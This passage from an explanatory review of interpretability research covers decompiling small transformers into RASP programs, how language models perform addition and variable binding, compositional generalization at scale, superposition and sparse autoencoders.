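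Huang and colleagues proved that the resulting program gives the same output as the network for every input, provided that using a fixed scale in layer normalization doesn't change the network's behaviour. Layer normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size before most of the transformer's steps. The scale normally depends on the whole vector, so each contribution affects all the others and the routes cannot stay separate. The method therefore replaces the varying scale with a fixed one.

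The next stage shortens the program by causal intervention, which replaces a variable with a constant and measures how much the network's predictions change. Testing millions of lines one at a time would take too long, so gradient descent adjusts many replacements together, with a penalty for every connection that remains. The method starts with large groups of lines, so it never has to write out the full program. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "is equal to" or "is one position earlier".

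Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs. A match means the same prediction at every scored position, so if one symbol differs in a list of 100, the whole list fails. They trained the transformers on inputs of up to about 50 symbols but tested the programs on inputs of up to 150, so the programs also had to match the networks' behavior on inputs longer than those in training.

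For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the program of 16,201,616 lines shrank to three lines. The short program spreads attention evenly over the string to get each symbol's share, then outputs the symbol with the largest share. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task had a full translation of only 56 lines, which shrank to the same three-line program. Most of the larger network's apparent complexity was therefore irrelevant to its answers.

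### Four lines that match brackets

Another transformer learned to check brackets. Its input consists of opening brackets, written `a`, and closing brackets, written `b`, with at most four open at once. After each symbol, the network has to output everything that may come next: `a`, `b` or the end of the string. With plainer names, the program that Huang and colleagues recovered is:

```
1. shares   = aggregate(no scores, token)
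2. verdicts = element_wise_op(shares)
3. scores   = project(verdicts)
4. allowed  = yes_or_no(scores)
```

Line 1 uses no relevance scores, so it gives every position equal weight. The variable `shares` then contains the proportions of `a`, `b` and a start marker in the string so far.

Line 2 uses these proportions to determine which symbols to allow. It allows `b` if there are more `a`'s than `b`'s, and the end if there are equally many. Whether it allows another `a` depends on how many brackets are open, which can't be calculated from the shares of `a` and `b` alone. The start marker always occurs exactly once, so its share corresponds to one symbol. If the share of `a` minus the share of `b` is less than four times the share of the start marker, fewer than four brackets are open, and another `a` is allowed.

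Line 3 passes each result to the matching output symbol. Line 4 converts the scores into a separate yes-or-no decision for each symbol. Three short inputs show the result:

| String so far | Start | a | b | Open brackets | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | a or end |
| a a b | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a or b |
| a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |

A programmer would probably keep a counter, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The transformer instead processes all the brackets together and uses the proportions of opening and closing brackets. The longer the string, the less one bracket changes these proportions. After 150 symbols, one open bracket more or less changes the difference between them by under 0.014. This may be why the network made no mistakes on strings of up to 100 symbols but got 1.7% of those between 101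 and 150 wrong, whereas a counter would work equally well at both lengths.

The program is also harder to understand than its four lines suggest. Line 2 contains a function from the trained network that the method did not replace with a simple operation. Huang and colleagues worked out the rules for `a`, `b` and the end by looking at what the function did with sample inputs. Across the programs they present, simple operations replaced only 34% of the `select` steps, 30% of the `project` steps and 19% of the functions applied at each position. The method finds which quantities matter and how they flow through the program, but people often still have to work out what the program does to them.

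Some other programs needed less interpretation. To copy a list that has no repeated items, one transformer labels each position with the item before it. If it has just written 23, it finds the position labelled 23 and writes the item there. Earlier theoretical work had proposed exactly this program. To sort a list, another transformer pays most attention to numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, then picks the number that received the most attention.

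### When decompilation succeeded

Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program for the task exists. If transformers generalize because they learn such programs, the networks that generalize should be the ones that researchers can decompile. Huang and colleagues' main results largely fit this prediction. For each task, the team kept the network that generalized best and counted it as generalizing if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right.

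| Tasks | Total | Generalized | Generalized and decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The method failed on the best networks for all six tasks where the networks did not generalize. The tasks included repeating a string of random symbols, adding binary numbers, and checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

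Generalization makes decompilation much more likely, but repeating the training with different random starting weights revealed exceptions. On a task involving three interleaved strings, the method decompiled two of ten networks even though none of the ten generalized. On a copying task, all ten networks generalized, but the method decompiled only seven.

The repeated training also showed that differently organized networks can run the same program. Ten networks that found the most frequent symbol had seven different patterns of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. A D-RASP program doesn't specify which attention head performs an operation, just as a Python program doesn't specify where in memory a variable is stored. One would expect such agreement if these programs describe a real property of the networks and not just the habits of the people who interpret them.

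### Missing programs and missed programs

When the method fails, either the network has no short program or the method failed to find one. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for networks that do not generalize, arguing that these networks rely on rules of thumb that no short RASP program captures. They call the failures an insight into transformers rather than a shortcoming of the method.

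Some of Huang and colleagues' further tests support this. The fixed scale for layer normalization might have caused the failures, so they restored the original normalization and pruned again. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. The long inputs were another possible cause, since a network may behave erratically at lengths absent from its training data. They took six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on much longer ones, and required the programs to match them only on the shorter inputs. The method then found short programs for three of the six networks but still failed on the other three.

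However, the method could not decompile five networks, one for each of five formal languages, that got every test string right at every length. Fixing the scale of layer normalization changed their behaviour. One of them checked brackets with at most three open at once. The method found programs for limits of two, four and twelve, so a limit of three very likely has a short solution too. The network probably uses the rescaling in its computation, for instance to enlarge small differences between proportions, and D-RASP has no operation for this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program for this reason.

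A network trained to copy lists raises a similar doubt. After 1,400 training steps, it correctly copied 99.9% of lists of up to 50 items and 81% of lists of 101 to 150 items, but the method could not decompile it. Once training finished, the network correctly copied 99.1% of the longer lists, and the method recovered a program. The earlier version probably already contained most of the same mechanism. Because the method either recovers a program or fails, it cannot distinguish a network that nearly follows a short program from one that does not come close to following one.

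Whether a program counts as short also depends on the programming language. Another of the five formal languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A Python program can check this with a single variable that stores the latest 0 or 1. But theorists have shown that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express the rule. The failure to decompile this network is consistent with that result, so it is stronger evidence about what RASP can express than about whether the network follows a rule.

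MIPS and D-RASP have almost opposite strengths. MIPS recovered a program from a recurrent network that checks whether the number of 1s so far is even, a task that needs only two states. Huang and colleagues' best transformer for a similar task never learned the general rule, so there was no correct program to recover. But a three-line D-RASP program describes a transformer that finds the most frequent symbol, while MIPS failed on recurrent networks that did the same job. Those networks had learned the task perfectly, but they did it using continuous quantities, and MIPS can only write programs that use bits and whole numbers.

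## Whether language models have learned rules, rules of thumb or both

Unlike a small transformer trained only to sort lists, a language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text. It may have learned a rule that works for every sum, or a set of rules of thumb that each work for some sums and occasionally fail. Arithmetic is a good test case because we know the correct answers and several programs that produce them. McCoy and colleagues' formula described how GPT-OSS stores the numbers in a sum, but not how the model calculates with them. Three studies of other models examine the calculation, and their findings seem at first to disagree.

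### Hidden units that each recognize a pattern

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Most of their detailed results come from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They gave it bare problems such as "226 - 68 =" and used causal interventions to find which parts of the network affected its answers. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Hidden units in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers.

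About 200 hidden units per layer (1.5%) were enough for this. Many respond to a pattern that a person can recognize. One switches on for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Such a unit can't single out 158, but several together can. If one unit boosts 150 to 180, another boosts 140 to 160 and a third boosts numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

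The researchers wrote a procedure that compares each unit's activity with a list of patterns they had noticed, and it matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation. Switching off all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, with a larger drop on problems that fitted the pattern. Other patterns still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. The team also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved earlier in training. Even in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, switching off 25 relevant units per layer left almost no correct answers, so the patterns don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

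The selected attention heads and layers reproduced 96% of the full model's score for the correct answer, averaged over the four operations. That figure shows where the calculation happens but doesn't measure how well the named patterns explain it, and it covers only problems that the model gets right. The patterns explain mistakes less well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail where too few patterns applied. In the problems it got wrong, the units gave the correct answer slightly less support.

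### Addition on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from the vectors that represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In all three, a number's vector records its position on four circles and along a line. Counting upwards completes a circle every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, while the position on the line keeps increasing. A circle drawn out along a line is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalized helix. To add two numbers, one adds their angles on each circle, as in the modular addition networks. For 36 + 59, this gives:

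| Steps per circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle alone could determine the last two digits, but the smaller ones widen the margin between neighbouring numbers, as the extra circles did in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The line distinguishes numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same last two digits.

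To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, inserted a vector for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The model's own vector raised the score by 8.34, and a vector computed from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A summary of the same size, made from the directions in which the vectors varied most, raised it by 6.13. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than this summary, so the vectors probably contain further structure that other tasks use.

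They then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. Hidden units in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers also replaced the inputs of 4,587 important hidden units with a formula made of waves and straight lines, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

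Kantamneni and Tegmark established what form the numbers take before and after the addition, but not how the model adds them. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm, though they could not isolate that calculation. Finding the helix of the sum doesn't show which algorithm the model used, because the pizza algorithm also ends with the right position on a circle.

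### A rough size and an exact last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's hidden units using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once and many of which have a recognizable meaning. They then graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the second network, they tested its main steps by changing features in Haiku itself.

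For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths:

- One path estimates the size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. The estimate here is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. This method doesn't carry the 1. That fits the result for Llama 3.1 8B in *Parasite Features*, where deleting the dimensions that supposedly held a carried digit hardly affected addition.

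When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it gave a different explanation, saying that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

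Haiku's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 looks like one entry in a memorized table, and the model uses it in many contexts besides bare sums. It is active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model has to predict when a measurement ends, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A programmer would call such a reusable feature a subroutine, a piece of code that many parts of a program can use.

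Other parts of the process may be less general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites a study which found that the attention connections carrying numbers to the end of a bare sum were not enough for word problems or code. The two results are compatible, because a model could use the same addition step but find the numbers by different routes. How Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition is still unknown.

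### Three descriptions of one mechanism

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both Nikankin and colleagues' study and Kantamneni and Tegmark's, so these networks must contain both the heuristics and the helix. The findings differ largely because the researchers looked in different places. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to a hidden unit's fixed function, while Nikankin and colleagues examined its output, the activation.

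Suppose the number going into a unit is

`cos(2π * (a + b - 8) / 10)`

A cosine wave that repeats every 10 and peaks at 8 equals 1 if the sum ends in 8, 0.81 if it ends in 7 or 9, and less for every other digit. If a unit takes this wave as input and switches on only above 0.9, it responds only to sums that end in 8. The same unit can therefore be described as using a wave, based on its input, or a rule of thumb about last digits, based on its output. Waves with longer periods and a linear term can produce units that respond to a range of sums, such as 150 to 180.

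One of Haiku's two paths computes the last digit, which corresponds to the circle of ten. The other estimates the rough size, which corresponds to the line and the circle of 100. Haiku is a different model, so this correspondence is only suggestive. The case is stronger for GPT-J and Pythia, where the two accounts mostly seem to describe successive stages of one mechanism.

They still disagree about whether that mechanism counts as an algorithm. A mechanism that combines partial conditions can still be one. For example, a method that always gets the last digit right and always estimates the size to within 5 is correct for every sum, and McCracken and colleagues describe small networks that add perfectly by combining approximate groups of numbers. The mechanism is a rule of thumb to the extent that its conditions fail. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong and Llama 3.1 8B only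 about a fiftieth, so by that standard GPT-J is much further from having a rule. For a different task, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

These results come from models released between 2021 and 2024, which worked without written steps on numbers that mostly fit into one token. Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, receive each digit as a separate token and need a further step to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such models might add differently, since the methods people use depend on separate digits. Michaud and colleagues' recurrent network learned to carry when it received one digit at a time.

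### Patterns that any word can fill

Even a perfect adder handles only numbers, whereas Marcus's rules over variables can apply to anything. In 1999 he and his colleagues used patterns such as ABA ("fig lamp fig") and ABB ("fig lamp lamp") to argue that seven-month-old infants learn such rules.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of problem to Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples of one pattern and the first two words of a third. Because they chose the words at random, associations between particular words could not help. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly. For an ABA prompt that ends with "moon cup", Yang and colleagues propose these steps:

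1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each example with the two before it, and record that it is an A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back at the examples and predict that another A comes next.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills A in the unfinished pattern, which is "moon".

To find the heads, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word filled different variables. "Lamp fig lamp" and "fig lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but that last word is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. Copying the relevant heads' output between the prompts shifted the model towards the other pattern's answer, although the word at that position was unchanged. Disabling the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to disable almost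 all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to do as much damage.

This is the kind of evidence required to support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, because it shows internal states that stand for variables and affect the answer. But the variables are not completely abstract, since the output of the abstraction and induction heads still contains some information about which word fills the variable. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably only approximates their three steps, and suggest that this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason. Such an approximation is closer to Smolensky's position than to strict implementation. Yang and colleagues also chose the heads using just 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so their account does little to explain the 5% it gets wrong.

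In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 only on ABA and ABB patterns. These networks developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They kept the two words of the unfinished pattern in separate parts of a vector and, depending on the rule, rotated the vector so that the right word reached the output. Different mechanisms can therefore implement the same rule, much as Huang and colleagues' differently organized networks yielded the same program.

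Li and Webb measured how far a network relied on an abstract variable by editing it. They took the average difference between the activations for the two rules, added it at the third word of the example, and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. This "flip rate" depended heavily on the training data:

| What varied in training | Less varied data | More varied data |
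|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Roles that a word could fill | Always the same one: near 0% | Either one: 98% |

The networks trained on 200 examples failed on new problems. The other two comparisons are more revealing, because the networks with low flip rates still did well on new problems of the familiar kind. If a word is always an A in training, a network can learn that fact about the word and ignore the pattern. Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by swapping the words' roles in the test. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test, but those with larger vocabularies did not.

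The architecture mattered much less. A plain layered network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task instead of 20,000. Lake and Baroni had also found that two copies of one transformer performed differently because of how varied their training was. Li and Webb went further and showed that variety changes the mechanism as well as the score.

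### A shortcut that survives the rule

Networks with small vocabularies in Li and Webb's experiment did eventually develop high flip rates if training continued for long enough. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed such a change in detail. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on short programs like this one:

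```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line asks for the value of z, which is 8. The actual programs had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and the answer could be up to four steps away. Training passed through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | Favoured a number from the first or second line |
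| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Followed the assignments |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked fairly well because long chains of assignments tended to begin near the top of the program.

To see how the finished network found its answers, Wu and colleagues replaced activations with those it produced on a copy of the program that began with a different number. In the example, the network first holds the 8 where it appears, then copies it to the "b" in `q = b`, then to the "q" in `z = q`. It stores numbers and variable names in different directions of its vectors. Swapping only the directions for numbers had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only those for names, 87%. Wu and colleagues compare this to a computer's addressable memory, where a program uses a variable's name to look up its value.

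However, the network kept its shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, an early layer usually sends that number straight to the final position, and the network uses the slower method only when the shortcut would fail. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, by contrast, weight decay removed the memorized answers once the network had learned the rule. A network that is right more than 99.9% of the time can therefore contain both a rule and a rule of thumb and use them on different inputs. The account of the rule is also incomplete for programs with four steps, where the rule has the most to do, because the researchers lost track of the number after the second step.

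Haiku shows the same mixture on a geography question. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", as a program with a variable for the state would. They report that this two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut to the answer.

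### How much of a model anyone has explained

Each percentage in these studies covers one narrow task, and usually only the problems that the model already solves. None measures how much of a model's ordinary behaviour researchers can explain. Lindsey and colleagues come closest to an overall figure, reporting that they found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the findings they present cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

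In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied all 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each head, they showed a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, how the head distributed its attention over simple stories, and asked for a Python function that would predict this from the text alone. The work cost about $150. They then gave every head the best-fitting program from the whole collection, which was nearly always written for a different head.

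They score the fit by dividing the overlap between real and predicted attention by the total area the two cover. If a head gives three words shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the score is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%. The average score was 79% for Llama-3B. The paper gives averages of 69% in its main text and 61% in its appendix for GPT-2, and 74% and 67% for TinyLlama. The fit was much worse for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words.

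Next, Hayes and colleagues ran the models with programs in place of the real attention, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. On multiple-choice tests, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without much loss. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

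Their control experiment weakens that conclusion. They switched the heads off in the same order instead of replacing them with programs. This made almost no difference on the multiple-choice tests until they had removed about half the heads in GPT-2 or a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-fitting heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, which a short program can easily imitate, but the models work almost as well without them. For predicting text, replacing heads with programs did work better than switching them off at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

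A program of this kind also predicts only which tokens an attention head attends to. The weights still determine what information the head passes on, and the program does not describe what the hidden units compute. Llama 3 8B and GPT-J do most of their addition in those units, so even a perfect program for every attention pattern would not explain how either model adds 36 and 59.

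## Whether larger networks move closer to programs or further away

The claim that networks and programs eventually converge is incomplete until someone says what grows. A network can gain weights, layers, training data or training time, and the three views suggest different effects of each:

| What grows | Implementation view | Approximation view | Difference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Room for a full symbol system | A closer fit to rules, if size is the relevant limit | Room for more special cases |
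| Variety of data | Rules become cheaper than lists | Fewer gaps between familiar combinations | More patterns that rules only summarize |
| Layers | More program steps in one pass | More chances to clean up noisy symbols | Longer chains of unreadable steps |
| Training time | Rules replace memorized answers | Soft choices harden | Shortcuts stay beside any rule |

The evidence on training time is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' network lost its memorized answers as training continued, but Wu and colleagues' network kept its shortcut after learning the rule. Extra layers let a transformer do more steps in sequence, though it still has to learn those steps in training. Extra weights don't necessarily lengthen the program, since Huang and colleagues recovered the same three-line program from a small transformer and a larger one. Most experiments on growth vary the number of weights and the amount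 of data.

### Training on some combinations and testing on others

If each task combines three parts out of 16, there are 560 possible sets. With 32 parts there are 4,960. When the number of parts doubles, a network that memorizes every set therefore needs almost nine times the capacity, while a network that learns the parts and a rule for combining them needs only about twice as much. Networks should therefore be more likely to learn the rule as the number of parts grows, provided that training can find it.

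Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this with ordinary layered networks in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built tasks from parts, each of which is a matrix of weights. Each task selects a few parts, multiplies each one by a number between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together. It then multiplies the input by this sum and applies ReLU and a fixed output layer. As a simplified example, suppose the parts are single numbers, with A equal to 2 and B equal to -1. A task that uses all of A and half of B multiplies its input by 1.5, so 4 becomes 6. The network receives the input and a description of the task. It trains on some combinations of parts and is tested on the rest.

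Results on the held-out combinations improved as the researchers added training tasks, hidden units or layers. When each task combined up to three of 16 parts, large enough networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence and a handful of worked examples. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

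Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of parts, so larger networks need not use their extra capacity to memorize more. They did not prove that gradient descent finds this solution. But they could read the parts of a task from the hidden activations with a linear map, and this worked best in the networks that generalized best.

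The networks failed if a part never appeared in training, or if one group of parts never occurred together with the others. They also had trouble with parts that appeared only rarely. More data of the same kind may therefore not help. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy on images with unfamiliar combinations fell by 27% to 95%. Adding more images of familiar combinations was not enough to fix this, but adding more varied concepts helped.

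The effect of size is less consistent. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' claim on visual reasoning puzzles and found no noticeable improvement from networks with one million weights to those with 25 million. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that wider and deeper transformers were better at combining known relations, but their ability to draw analogies did not improve steadily with size and sometimes got worse. Changing the learning rate restored the deeper networks' performance, so a larger network can look less capable simply because its training settings don't suit it.

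### New combinations that are not new functions

Redhardt and colleagues' tasks add their parts together, so the order of the parts doesn't matter. Order does matter in most programs, because each step works on the result of the previous one. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of such steps and finds a flaw in the usual test.

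Suppose a network has learned to shift every letter of a string one place along the alphabet and then sort the letters, so "cab" becomes "dbc" and then "bcd". We then test it on the reverse order, which it was not trained on. Sorting "cab" gives "abc", and shifting that gives "bcd", the same answer as before. Because both orders give the same result for most strings, the network can succeed by reusing the function it already learned, without combining the two operations.

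To remove such coincidences, Pruthi and colleagues used random tables that replace each letter with another, and no two chains of these tables did the same thing. Small transformers that gave only the final answer got none of the unfamiliar chains right, even chains of just two tables. Transformers that wrote out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on unfamiliar chains of the same length as those in training. They did well at other lengths only if those were close to the training length, whereas a program with a loop would work at any length.

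With ordinary string operations such as sorting, the accuracy of transformers that answered directly depended on how many test chains had an equivalent in training. It was 4% when none did and 70% when all did. Here, two chains count as equivalent if they agree on just 1% of inputs. When equivalence required agreement on half the inputs, accuracy on chains without an equivalent was 28%. The networks could therefore make some use of partly similar functions, but they did not have a general method for running a chain.

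Larger models showed a similar pattern. Transformers with 12 layers behaved much like those with three, and so did Google's Gemma 3 1B after further training. Llama 3 8B became much better at predicting the output of Python programs when its extra training included other programs for the same function, but hardly improved without them.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) compares models over a wider range of sizes. It gave further training to three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights. Training on single steps left all three at or near zero on two-step problems. Adding suitable two-step examples produced these success rates on new problems, where one correct answer in 64 attempts counts as a success:

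| Weights | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 8 billion | 20.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 32 billion | 25.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Larger models did better on problems with the number of steps they had practised, but very little better on problems with more steps. If the models had learned a procedure they could repeat, three steps should not have been so much harder than two. However, the experiment measures what a little extra training adds, not everything these models can do.

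### Three features in two dimensions

Even a network that gives the right answers may store its features in a way that no programmer would choose. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks. Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to record three features. It can place them 120° apart:

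- A is (1, 0).
- B is (-0.5, 0.87).
- C is (-0.5, -0.87).

The layer stores the sum of the active features. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector and the feature's direction, then applies ReLU.

| Active features | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
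| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can represent one feature at a time perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative readings. Two features active together weaken each other, and three cancel out. The arrangement is useful if the features rarely occur together. In a program, by contrast, reading one variable never depends on what the others contain.

A third dimension would let each feature have its own axis. Features have to overlap only when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions (*Emergent phases of superposition*, 2026). If the number of useful features were fixed, a wide enough network would not need superposition. Language models don't seem to be near that point. Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they analysed (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025).

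They also found that the squared overlap between features falls in inverse proportion to a model's width. This trend fits the approximation view, because Smolensky listed vanishing overlap as one of the limits in which symbolic rules become exact. But the overlap never reaches zero as long as there are more features than dimensions.

Superposition also creates connections that serve no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That connection exists only because the two tokens share a small space with thousands of others.

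Removing the 70% of these connections with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, compared with a total of roughly 3.3. Yet the researchers estimate that the helpful connections alone outnumber the original model's weights. The parts of their description are more meaningful than the weights, but the description is much longer. They suspect that a better choice of features would shorten it.

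### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each activation vector as the sum of a few of them. The approximation is never exact, and researchers call the error "dark matter".

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that larger autoencoders, whose dictionaries can include rarer features, mostly had difficulty with the same passages as smaller ones. A linear map could predict about half of the remainder the autoencoders left unexplained from the original activations, so it was not just random noise. This suggests that a longer list of features would still miss something systematic.

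But only the autoencoder grew in these comparisons, so the result doesn't show that larger language models are harder to describe. The autoencoder may also miss real features, which is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows its true features.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a language model whose hidden units serve as known features, so researchers can check how well their tools recover them. The model writes children's stories, and in each layer only eight of the 8,192 hidden units can be active for any token. An autoencoder of exactly the right size recovered the units' output directions with an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 would be perfect. A transcoder, which imitates the layer's computation instead of just rebuilding its output, reached 0.709. At least part of what a tool fails to explain in a network can therefore come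 from the tool.

A language model's individual neurons may also be more useful than researchers searching for hidden features assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

### Facts and exceptions

A simpler reason to expect larger models to move away from short programs is that they have room for more facts. No rule derives a person's telephone number from their name. A thousand random seven-digit numbers contain about 23,000 bits, so any program that gives them all correctly must contain at least roughly that much data. Irregular verbs, place names and dates of battles add to the total, though many follow partial patterns that reduce how much they add.

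The shortest exact description of a language model probably grows as the model learns more. This doesn't make the model less like a program, because programs also use databases. A program with ten pages of rules and a million pages of facts is long, but a person could still understand how it works. The important question is whether a network keeps its facts apart from its rules. In Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, the same weights handled both regular verbs and exceptions, so nobody could remove the exceptions and leave the rule.

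A designer can enforce some separation. When researchers at OpenAI built transformers that were easier for people to read, they added a table recording which tokens tend to follow which others, so that the rest of the network would not have to memorize those frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries.

### Networks with most weights held at zero

That table was a minor part of the design. The main feature was that most of the other weights were exactly zero, so each unit had only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained these networks on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest networks.

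They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks that predicted code equally well.

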